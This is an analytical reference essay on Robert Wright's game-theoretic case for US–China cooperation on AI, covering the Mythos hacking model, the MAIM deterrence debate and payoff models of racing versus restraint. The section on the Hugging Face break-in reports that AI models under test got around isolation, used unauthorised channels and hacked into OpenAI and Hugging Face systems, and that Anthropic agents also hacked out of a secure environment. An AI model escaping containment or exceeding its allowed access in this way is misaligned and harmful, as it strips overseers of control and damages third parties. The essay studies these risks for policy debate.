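# Robert Wright's non-zero-sum case against a US–China AI race

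## Wright's thesis that history favours non-zero-sum cooperation

Robert Wright is an American journalist who has written about evolution, religion and technology since the 1980s. In *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000), which gave his NonZero Newsletter and podcast their name, he argued that history tends to draw people into ever larger webs of mutually beneficial cooperation. His sixth book, *The God Test* (2026), applies the same ideas to artificial intelligence. The *Fortune* profile *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that countries can manage AI safely only by coordinating, and that the logic of an arms race rules out such coordination.

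### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum games

Wright takes his terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, one side loses whatever the other gains. His usual example is singles tennis.

| Result of the point | Player A | Player B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B wins | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can gain together or lose together. In an interview excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*, Wright gives the example of partners in a doubles match, where every point is either good for both partners or bad for both.

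| Result of the point | Partner A | Partner B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair wins | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| The pair loses | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Most real dealings mix zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. A merchant and a customer both want the sale to happen, but they disagree about the price.

The term "non-zero-sum" describes the possible payoffs and does not imply that the players will reach the better ones. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of how they can fail. Suppose two traders who will never deal with each other again agree to exchange goods by post. Each can send the goods or an empty box.

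| | B sends goods | B sends empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends goods** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A sends empty box** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B sends the goods, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by dealing honestly. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating too and nothing by dealing honestly. A does better by cheating in either case, and B's payoffs are the same, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. They share an interest in honest exchange, and both may know it, but that is not enough to make them deal honestly.

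Talking beforehand helps only a little, since a cheat can easily make a false promise. Each trader also needs some reason to trust the other's promise, and repeated dealing can supply one. *Trust and Communication* (2002), an extract from the book on the weblog Nonzero, describes the political scientist Robert Axelrod's experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which showed that cooperation can take hold even without formal communication. Wright thinks this could explain stable cooperation in a very small society, where the same people meet day after day. Strangers in a large society have no such history with each other, so they need other ways to communicate and to hold each other to a bargain.

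### The argument of *Nonzero*

Wright states the pattern in the introduction to *Nonzero*, which the website KurzweilAI republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001). A new technology makes a new kind of mutual gain possible. People then develop social structures to achieve it, which makes them depend on more people than before. Competition between societies spreads the change because, Wright argues in the book, a society has to adopt new technologies and reap their mutual gains to stay strong. The larger society that results produces further technologies, and the sequence starts again. Wright thinks this process began at least 15,000 years ago and has led from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and states to a world economy.

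Wright accepts that plenty of non-zero-sum games end badly or let the strong exploit the weak, and he claims only that mutual benefit wins out on balance and over the long run. He uses "destiny" to mean something very likely, as a poppy seed is likely to become a poppy if nothing eats it first.

The book compares two hunter-gatherer peoples of North America, an example the political scientist Fukuyama summarises in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a largely favourable review. The Shoshone had hardly any organisation above the family, while the peoples of the northwestern Pacific coast had something close to a government. Wright attributes the difference to how many problems of collective action each had solved, that is, how many tasks they had learned to do together that no family could do alone. The obvious rival explanation is that the coast was much richer in food. Wright resists treating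 the environment as the main cause, because he holds that intelligent people in competition with one another will innovate without a push from outside. The comparison cannot settle the matter, since the two peoples differed in both surroundings and organisation, but it does show that social complexity can vary a great deal among hunter-gatherers.

War plays a large part in Wright's account. Two villages fighting over land are playing a zero-sum game with each other, which makes the game within each village strongly non-zero-sum, because its people will keep or lose the land together. Fukuyama reads Wright as saying that societies grew first by cooperating to get food and to trade, and then under pressure from rivals. The economist Samuel Bowles gives conflict a similar role, tracing both the national state and generous civic norms to conflict between groups combined with reduced inequality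 and conflict within them. Turchin, in *Is War Creative*, goes further and calls warfare the reason humans learned to cooperate at all. He expects war to end itself once the cooperation it produces includes all of humanity.

That last step is the doubtful one, because humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. If the world came down to two great blocs, their rivalry would give each a reason to organise internally but would keep them from joining. Wright's substitute is a shared danger. In Time's *Games Species Play*, his adaptation of the book, he calls nuclear war a lose-lose game "that you win by not playing". He told Lichtenberg that AI now resembles the alien visitor in the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, who orders the people of Earth to form a global community. The New Republic's reviewer of *The God Test* replies that the nuclear threat has existed for more than 80 years and has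 made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. This is too sweeping, since the nuclear powers did negotiate limits on their arsenals, and governments agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, a case Wright cited in a 2003 lecture, *Technology and Interdependence*.

Still, a shared danger replaces rivalry only as a motive to cooperate. Rivalry also eliminated societies that failed to cooperate, so Wright's pattern is largely a record of the survivors. With only one planet, there is no such selection and no second attempt. The mechanism's success among bands and states is therefore weak evidence about how it will work for the world. Wright himself allows for failure, remarking in the introduction to *Nonzero* that "we could blow up the world".

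### The noosphere and *The God Test*

Wright's account of the planetary stage draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard coined the word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, for the network of thought that telephones, radio and television were creating around the Earth. He described it as a "brain of brains", with human brains for neurons. In *The God Test*, Wright (2026) adds that some of the neurons will now be AIs. He thinks this makes a global brain more necessary, because nothing else can realistically protect human interests in the coming age. It also makes building one more dangerous, because a network that depends on AI can go wrong in ways that Teilhard's could not.

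The book introduces AI to general readers, with this idea as its frame. Wright argues that AI will bring the most abrupt transformation in human history, and that people can steer it towards a good outcome, but only if they greatly change how they think. The early chapters explain how language models learn, the middle ones cover deception, power-seeking and arms races, and the later ones cover world governance and "enlightenment". Wright uses "enlightenment" to mean a less self-centred view of the world, including cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how another party sees a situation.

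Wright's central political claim is that some kind of global brain is coming regardless, and that people can either build it gradually and cooperatively or throw it together in a crisis. The host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast reads out a passage in *The God We Deserve*, an interview from June 2026, in which Wright describes the choice as "whether you build yourself a home or stumble your way into a prison". Wright borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for any mechanism that coordinates the whole world, which could be a loose democratic arrangement, a dictatorship or rule by AI. He wants only as much centralised power as is needed to keep the technology under control.

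Even if Wright is right about the direction of history, it does not guarantee a good form of planetary government. Fukuyama argued in his review of *Nonzero* that such a government might arrive only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and epidemics, and then as a giant police state.

Reviewers of *The God Test* have mostly preferred its diagnosis to its remedies. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Wright’s The God Test* (2026), agreed with much more of the book than he disagreed with. The critic George Scialabba (2026) thought the case for international governance of AI was obvious, but observed that the case for nuclear disarmament was obvious 60 years ago. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) praised the book as an accessible overview but called its solutions overly simplistic.

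### Whether history has a direction

President Clinton called *Nonzero* "astonishing" and urged White House staff to read it, according to Radical Middle's *Robert Wright’s gloom-defying book Nonzero* (2005). Reviewers of the new book have repeated earlier objections to *Nonzero*, above all to its claim that evolution tends towards complexity.

The New Republic's reviewer calls that claim "nonsense". Bacteria, worms and algae are still here, many simple creatures evolved quite recently, and many complex ones have died out. Finite Ape's *The God Test*, by a long-time reader of Wright, objects that natural selection favours complexity in some conditions and simplicity in others; cats' brains shrank under domestication. These examples count against the idea that all life is becoming more complex. They are weaker evidence against the claim Wright needs, that the most complex forms of life and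 society have become more complex over time.

Andrew Berry, who reviewed *Nonzero* in the London Review of Books, accepts that life and societies have become more complex but asks whether this needs a special explanation. Following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, he points out that life began about as simple as it could be, so even aimless change would produce some more complex forms. He says the same of societies. Wright's evidence for something more than drift is that similar forms of complexity arose repeatedly. Many-celled life evolved several times independently, and cities arose separately in the Middle East, China and Central America. Berry finds this interesting but inconclusive, because it suggests a common cause without showing that the cause is mutual gain. City life requires cooperation, but it does not follow that cities arose from an impulse to cooperate. Berry also thinks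 it is close to a truism that cooperation leads to complexity.

The science writer Michael Shermer (2000), in *Chicken Soup for the Evolutionist's Soul*, objects that Wright piles up favourable examples but offers no data on whether non-zero-sum dealings have grown relative to zero-sum ones. Shermer's counterexample is the Neanderthals, who had brains as large as ours and lived in Europe for 200,000 years with almost no sign of change in their tools. The historian Roy Porter (2000), in *Just the same old story*, called the thesis the Enlightenment's idea of progress in new jargon, and found the claim that modern civilisation is more civilised unconvincing after the Gulag and the Holocaust. Porter's examples are a useful check because the states that ran the camps were large and highly organised, which shows that cooperation can grow in scale without a matching growth in decency.

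Wright usually replies to critics that direction does not require purpose. He uses "directionality" to mean a tendency that ordinary natural selection and cultural change produce, with no "spooky forces" behind it, as he told The Cognitive Revolution. He calls himself agnostic on the separate question of whether the process also has a purpose. The distinction is sound, but he blurs it somewhat in the introduction to *Nonzero*, where he says that the reasons for believing in a larger purpose are stronger than many scientists realise. His reply also does not answer the Finite Ape reviewer, who grants that a direction would need no mysterious force but denies that there is a direction at all.

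On this evidence, the thesis is stronger for human societies than for life in general. People can copy what works for their neighbours, and political and economic units have grown enormously since the last ice age. Wright has not shown why they grew or whether they will keep growing to a planetary scale.

Wright's policy argument does not depend on whether his historical thesis is true. Fukuyama, who shares his belief that history has a direction, noted that most games have several stable outcomes and that societies can stay stuck in a bad one for a very long time. Economists have argued that China did so for most of a millennium. Fukuyama concluded that the theory does not support Wright's preferences for particular forms of cooperation in the short run. Refuting the theory would not refute those preferences either. To argue that the United States and China should cooperate on AI, Wright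 has to show that both could come out of a race worse off, and that each could find grounds to trust the other's restraint. Neither point follows from the argument of *Nonzero*, and someone who sides with Gould about evolution can accept both. If the historical thesis fails, Wright loses one reason for optimism, because he can no longer say that the long-run odds favour cooperation.

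## The claim that the United States and China can both lose an AI race

Wright (2023) applied his ideas to AI policy in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, a June 2023 essay that also appeared in slightly different form in The Washington Post. He proposed a change in US foreign policy as large as the one the diplomat George Kennan set off in 1947 with a Foreign Affairs article that argued for "containing" the Soviet Union. Wright wanted a turn toward engagement, in which the United States would stop the slide into a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide AI.

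A summary of the Post version in *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (Wright, 2023) lists harms that Wright thought almost certain: waves of unemployment, new ways to stoke partisan conflict, and better tools for malicious hackers and for "mind hackers" who draw vulnerable people into dark worlds. His case did not rest on human extinction. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who hoped the two countries would recognise that "we're all in the same boat".

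That list is a weak basis for a new China policy. A government can respond to unemployment or partisan conflict with its own laws, whatever China does. Only the two kinds of hacker clearly threaten people across borders, and Wright's later writing relies much more on such threats.

### Dangers that cross borders

The argument has four steps:

1. Some of the dangers that AI creates cross national borders.
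2. A government cannot protect its people from those dangers by controlling AI only at home.
3. The United States and China could therefore both suffer a disaster, whichever of them has the better AI.
4. Each would therefore gain from coordinating with the other to prevent one.

In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss two examples of how both countries could lose. In one, an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, causing a pandemic much worse than Covid-19. American rules for American models would not prevent this if the person used a foreign model, and the infection would still reach the United States. In the other, a hacking system copies itself between data centres, taking over computing power and growing stronger as it spreads. Wright imagines such a system controlled by a group that answers to no state.

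The hacking example became less hypothetical in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. It had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and could usually build a tool to exploit them. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco so they could fix their software first.

Code that spreads by itself also has precedents. In *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript, the former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan points to two 2017 attacks that used such code, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya. NotPetya probably caused more than $10 billion in damage. Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, also describes an extortion scheme from early 2026 in which a few people, perhaps only one, had an AI system write the code.

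In Wright's third example, which involves no outside group, one government suffers a computer failure, mistakes it for the start of an attack by the other, and strikes back. *The future arrived this week* (Wright, 2026) notes that the commentator Noah Smith had relayed a question about why Washington had not used Mythos to hack China before Anthropic announced it. Officials in Beijing could ask the same question, Wright observed, and a government that suspects it is already under attack will read ambiguous evidence as evidence of an attack.

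Agreement between Washington and Beijing would help more with some of these dangers than with others. The two governments could do much on their own to avoid misreading each other, but a bioweapon or a loose hacking system could come from anywhere. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that AI governance "must be watertight everywhere", because one gap would let the danger through. Wright, in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, concluded from this that the two powers should put AI ahead of everything that divides them. But if one gap is enough, a deal between two countries would be a useful start and still leave the danger in place.

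National policy can also achieve more than the second step suggests. Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, both recommend "air-gapping", which means physically separating critical computers, such as those that run a power station, from the office network. Operators could have done this years ago but mostly have not. Fixing vulnerable software is also difficult, because some of the companies that made it no longer exist and critical infrastructure cannot shut down every week for an update. Better defences would reduce the damage from an attack but not remove the danger.

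Wright does not think the bioweapon or the self-spreading hacker especially likely, and he told Rozenshtein that both are less likely than disruption to jobs. His case for coordination therefore rests mostly on disasters that are improbable but would be very harmful, and its strength depends largely on how improbable they are.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 gave some evidence that such systems can escape their operators' control. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning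 shot" and said highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI was also slow to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that the agents reached other outside systems. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment.

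These incidents show that leading developers can lose control of a system that hacks. A larger American lead over China would not have helped, because the models that escaped were American. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that a Chinese open-source model even helped with the defence.

The break-in is weaker evidence that national policy is not enough. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and both it and Hugging Face are American companies, so stricter American rules might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could also stop the test runs more easily than anyone could stop a system that had copied itself abroad. The break-in is relevant to China because OpenAI forecasts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. If that forecast is right, American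 rules for American developers will cover a shrinking part of the danger.

### The dispute with Jordan Schneider

Mythos also led to Wright's sharpest exchange with a China hawk, his term for someone who sees China mainly as a dangerous adversary. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, had said that dialogue, including with China, was the answer to AI-powered hacking. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, replied on his podcast that dialogue would never stop states from wanting to hack one another. He said the problem was not like a pandemic, which endangers every country at once.

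In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* ("the Blob" is a nickname for the US foreign policy establishment), Wright (2026) compares the situation to "a global pandemic." Powerful autonomous AI hackers could be very bad for both the United States and China if a non-state group stole them or if an accident was misread. Because both countries could lose, the game is non-zero-sum.

There is evidence for Schneider's view. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* calls Huang's proposal "willfully naïve". Schneider recalls that President Obama tried to agree limits on hacking with Xi Jinping, and estimates that the truce lasted about three months. Chinese hackers have since broken into American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines. By August 2026, the AI Safety Newsletter was describing reports that Chinese and Iranian groups were using AI to attack on a much larger scale.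 People can worry about AI and still agree with Schneider on this point. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks superintelligence is probably coming, also found Huang's answer poor in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

But Schneider is mostly talking about deliberate espionage and sabotage by governments, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss, while Wright is mostly talking about AI systems that escape, that criminals steal, or that frighten a government into a mistake. China and the United States could keep spying on each other and still agree to guard their most dangerous models against theft.

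Schneider's own evidence makes one of Wright's scenarios more plausible. Buchanan expects that a state with a tool like Mythos would use it to quietly enter an adversary's networks and stay there. An American official who finds Chinese code in a power grid cannot easily tell whether it is there for spying or for an imminent attack.

Wright's use of the word "pandemic" supports his case less than he wants it to, though. Covid-19 threatened everyone, but the American and Chinese governments still spent much of the pandemic blaming each other.

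The two men also disagree less than their exchange suggests. In the conversation with Buchanan and Sulmeyer, Schneider acknowledged that there might have been more room for international dialogue if AI's first dramatic security use had been in biological or chemical weapons, which already have a global norm against them. In another ChinaTalk episode that April, the speakers debated whether Mythos was more like a nuclear weapon or a pandemic.

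Wright complained that neither Buchanan nor Sulmeyer mentioned an international agreement on AI cyberweapons. They did discuss norms, but without much hope. Sulmeyer recalled advice from Israeli colleagues that such efforts have to start before governments have invested too much in a technology to give it up, and he wondered whether it was already too late for AI. That is a reason for pessimism about cyberweapons, but it is also a reason to act quickly on any capability that states have not yet built into their plans.

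### The comparison with missile defence

Wright's precedent for restraint out of self-interest is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. Each side deterred the other by being able to strike back. If one had built defences that could stop most of a retaliatory strike, it could have attacked first and expected to survive. Its rival, anticipating this, would have had reason to build more missiles or attack sooner. The treaty limited these defences, which kept both governments open to retaliation and made a first strike less attractive.

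The treaty example answers the objection that a country cannot become safer by holding back a powerful technology, but it does not show how restraint in AI would work. The treaty kept the peace by preserving deterrence, which depends on knowing who attacked. Wright concedes that a missile has an obvious point of origin and a cyberattack usually does not, so governments cannot count on deterrence in the age of Mythos. An AI agreement would have to make both sides safer in some other way, and it would be harder to verify. The difficulty of identifying attackers also strengthens the case for worrying about accidents, since a government may retaliate against the wrong country.

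### When restraint pays

Rozenshtein suggested that even the most extreme hawks would agree that cooperation with China would be great, but they doubt the United States can get it. Showing that both countries could lose does not answer that doubt, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma can lose even though each does better by defecting.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, more commonly called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, explain that the name comes from a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to stay should stay too, and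 one who expects them to leave should go after a rabbit. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that no player can improve on by changing course alone. In one, everyone cooperates, and in the other, nobody does. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Babic and Wong also think AI competition resembles a stag hunt, but they argue largely from the gains of trade and shared development. A hawk can reply that those gains matter less than a military advantage. The argument from danger is harder to dismiss, and simple numbers show how it works. The payoffs here are this reference's own illustration and are not estimates of anything. Before counting any disaster, they are:

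| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Now suppose that racing, by one country or by both, brings a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each side 20. The expected cost to each is 20 × *p*, and it applies everywhere except where both restrain. If *p* is 0.02, the expected cost is 0.4:

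| *p* = 0.02 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US −0.4, China 3.6 |
| **US races** | US 3.6, China −0.4 | US 0.6, China 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3.6 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 0.6 by racing and −0.4 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, although both countries would prefer holding back together, which gives them 3 each, to racing each other, which gives them 0.6 each.

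If *p* is 0.1, the expected cost rises to 2:

| *p* = 0.1 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US −2, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China −2 | US −1, China −1 |

Now the United States does better to restrain if China restrains (3 against 2), and to race if China races (−1 against −2). This is a stag hunt, and the right choice depends on what the United States expects China to do. Let *q* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will restrain:

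- Restraining is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2.
- Racing is worth 2*q* − 1(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1.

Restraint is worth more than racing when 5*q* − 2 > 3*q* − 1, which means *q* > 0.5. The United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same, and the same threshold applies to China.

With these payoffs, the game changes from one kind to the other at *p* = 0.05, where a lone racer's payoff of 4 − 20*p* equals the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint. Above that point, restraint requires less trust as racing becomes more dangerous. At *p* = 0.2, the necessary *q* falls to 25%.

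Both games are non-zero-sum, and the two countries can lose together in either one. Wright's reply to Schneider, that a lose-lose outcome is possible, is therefore true whether the risk is 2% or 10%, but only the 10% risk gives either country a reason to restrain itself. So his case also depends on the shared danger being large and on both governments believing that it is, because a government that puts the risk at 2% will race even if the true figure is 10%. Much of the disagreement between Wright and the hawks may be about the size of this risk, which nobody knows.

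The illustration also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If competition made developers careless, so that a second racer raised the probability of disaster by more than five percentage points, joining the race would be a mistake even if a rival were already racing.

The value of *q* is also uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI itself could win the race and all humanity lose. It also notes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That might raise an American estimate of *q* somewhat, although a government can race without announcing it.

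### The daily returns from AI

The Finite Ape reviewer of *The God Test* objects that AI and nuclear weapons give their owners very different incentives. Nuclear weapons are useful mainly for deterrence or in war, so two rivals may be at least as well off if neither has them as if both do. AI does profitable work every day, and the firms and states that own it keep the returns. Even if both sides agreed to stop advancing AI, each would benefit from advancing it privately.

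In the illustration, this objection means that a lone racer gets more than 4. If the daily returns add 2, the payoff becomes 6. At *p* = 0.1, a lone racer can then expect 6 − 2 = 4, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 15% to make it a stag hunt again. If both countries raced, both would get the returns, which would raise each side's payoff from 1 to 3, or to 1 after the expected cost. That is still worse than mutual restraint. But if the returns added more than 4, both countries would do better racing than restraining even with a 10% chance of disaster, and they would have no reason to cooperate on restraint.

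Wright could answer that, under restraint, both countries would keep the income from the AI systems they already have and forgo only the extra return from the most dangerous ones. A ban on autonomous cyberweapons alone should cost them little. Mythos weakens this answer because, as Wright reports, Anthropic did not design it for hacking. The ability was a by-product of teaching it to write code, which is among the most profitable things AI does. An agreement broad enough to prevent another model like Mythos might have to restrict ordinary commercial progress as well, and the broader the agreement, the more each side gains by breaking it.

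## The claim that trying to win makes war more likely

Wright's other main argument against racing is that an American attempt to win could itself provoke a war with China, even without accidents or escaped software. Some of the people he disagrees with are as worried about AI as he is and want the United States to stay ahead for that reason.

### The case for a democratic lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027. He means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at least ten times as fast as people do. If one government's military controlled it and no other country had an equivalent, he doubts the others could defend themselves. He fears this most from the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States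 in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would not.

Amodei accepts that nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but he says AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Other countries might develop defences, but he thinks they would need comparably powerful AI to do so. Their security would then depend on a balance of power in AI. He doubts that this balance would last, because each generation of AI can help to build the next, so a small lead could become impossible to close. He concludes that no authoritarian country should reach this self-reinforcing stage first, and that the United States should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He also wants strict limits on what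 democratic governments and AI companies can do with the same power.

A lead might also give a developer time for safety work. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, thinks Anthropic reasons that researchers may be unable to make a superhuman AI safe until they have very capable AI to help them, and that a developer can slow down and work carefully at that point only if it is well ahead. He thinks Anthropic expects to have perhaps three to six months for this, in 2028 or 2029, and he does not like the odds. Wright replied that the plan depends on many assumptions, and that if the moment is so delicate, it makes more sense to slow down beforehand. Anthropic would also need a lead over every other developer, and its closest competitors are American, so keeping chips from China does not create that lead.

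Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in President Biden's White House, wants the United States to have a much longer lead over China. He told Sebastian Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that whoever has the better AI will have the advantage in cyberwarfare, and that AI will also improve logistics and battlefield decisions. Mallaby objected that a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. McGuire answered that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any Chinese advantage in deployment. He added that if the two countries had equal technology and China deployed it faster, the United States would be behind.

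### "But China"

The same fear appears in debates about domestic regulation as the "But China" argument that the United States cannot regulate its AI companies because rules would slow them down and China would win. In *But China!*, Kuo introduces it as the talking point that Wright thinks is most likely to lead people astray. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, recorded in 2024, Labenz passed on one explanation he had heard for its popularity, which was that presenting a proposal as a way to get ahead of China was one of the few ways to get anything done in a divided Washington.

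Wright told Rozenshtein that some people in Silicon Valley use the argument simply because it is convenient, but he does not include Amodei among them. Speaking to Lichtenberg, he called Amodei "sincere, more than most of these people", though he also called the idea of an existential race with China a "suicidal ideology".

A person's view on selling chips to China is a rough test of whether they sincerely fear Chinese AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) criticises a hands-off camp that opposes safety testing because it might let China win, but also opposes limits on chip sales to China. Someone who feared Chinese AI would need a good reason to supply it with chips. Some people argue that the sales would spread American technology around the world, so the test is not conclusive. Amodei passes it easily, since he opposes the sales and accepts that governments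 will have to regulate AI to some extent.

The argument that regulation would make the United States lose its AI lead to China is weak when applied to the laws American states have passed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main requirements of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The biggest companies must disclose what their models may and may not do, publish a safety policy, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. These requirements seem unlikely to erase the American lead. But Wright wants more than disclosure. He told Rozenshtein that when companies complain that regulation would slow them down, the right response is that this is "a feature, not a bug". If a policy is meant to slow American AI, it is fair to ask what China would do in the meantime.

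### The incentive to strike first

Suppose the United States is a few months from superintelligence, and both governments believe that whoever gets there first will dominate the other. China then has a strong reason to stop the American project, perhaps by bombing data centres, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Wright stresses that China has this reason even if the belief is false, as long as both governments hold it.

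Wright takes this point from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper gives two reasons for the trailing country to be afraid: if the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. This is a serious problem for the buffer argument, because the rival has most reason to attack during the months when the leader hopes to proceed carefully.

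The terms offered to the loser also matter. In their 2024 conversation, Wright and Labenz discussed an earlier essay by Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies gains such an advantage that its adversaries have to accept a deal. Labenz pointed out that nobody had said what the deal would be, or whether the Chinese government would survive it. A government in that position might well assume it would not. Labenz had just taken part in a war game set in 2027, in which the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were relatively benign. One game at a conference is weak evidence, but it illustrates that such a war doesn't require a rogue AI.

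Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two precedents for preventive attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both went on to build nuclear arsenals.

Some invented numbers help explain why governments hold back from attacking, and when they might not. Suppose the trailing country estimates a probability *d* that the leader will come to dominate it, which it would count as a loss of 100. If an attack would prevent this with probability *s* but bring a loss of *W*, it is worth making when *s* × *d* × 100 > *W*.

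| | Chance of success (*s*) | Cost to the attacker (*W*) | Worth it if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| Missile strike that risks nuclear war | 0.8 | 60 | 75% |

A government would try sabotage long before it launched missiles, so if a race leads to war, the war is more likely to escalate from sabotage than to begin with a surprise strike.

### Whether threats of sabotage can keep the peace

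Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage can be stabilising. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty preserved. Under MAIM, a country refrains from bidding for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project first. The rivals would start with spying and covert interference with training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missiles. The leader could not easily protect itself, because building a data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and insiders could still get at it.

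Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, doubts that MAIM would keep the peace, even with the paper's proposed safeguards. Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack, which is a fairly clear act. MAIM is supposed to deter an aggressive bid for dominance, and each government has to judge whether its rival is making one. The paper says that a country can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A government could therefore give its rival grounds for sabotage without knowing it. Wright's example is the export controls, which all three of the paper's authors support. He suspects that China finds them more threatening than American policymakers realise.

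Secrecy causes another difficulty. The authors want each side to make its readiness to sabotage well known, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also recommend covert methods, because training results are hard to predict and a hidden attack can pass for bad luck. An attack that looks like a bug doesn't warn the other side, and covert sabotage would make it more likely that someone mistakes a computer failure for an attack, as Wright fears.

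*Superintelligence Strategy* could reply that Wright has no way to opt out of MAIM. It presents MAIM as the existing situation, since rival powers can already sabotage each other's data centres. The paper agrees with him that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke dangerous countermeasures. It also expects the standoff to be temporary, because fear of sabotage gives both sides a reason to accept inspections. In its view, countries would break any treaty they signed without the threat of force.

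The disagreement is therefore largely about what would happen first. The authors expect threats to produce the transparency an agreement needs, while Wright fears a misunderstanding would lead to conflict before then. The Cold War gives some support to each view. Deterrence lasted and arms control followed, but the Cuban Missile Crisis first brought the world close to nuclear war.

This argument assumes that China's leaders see superintelligence as a route to dominance. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. If he is right, the incentive to strike first is weak for now, though American talk of a decisive advantage could strengthen it.

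### Export controls and Taiwan's "silicon shield"

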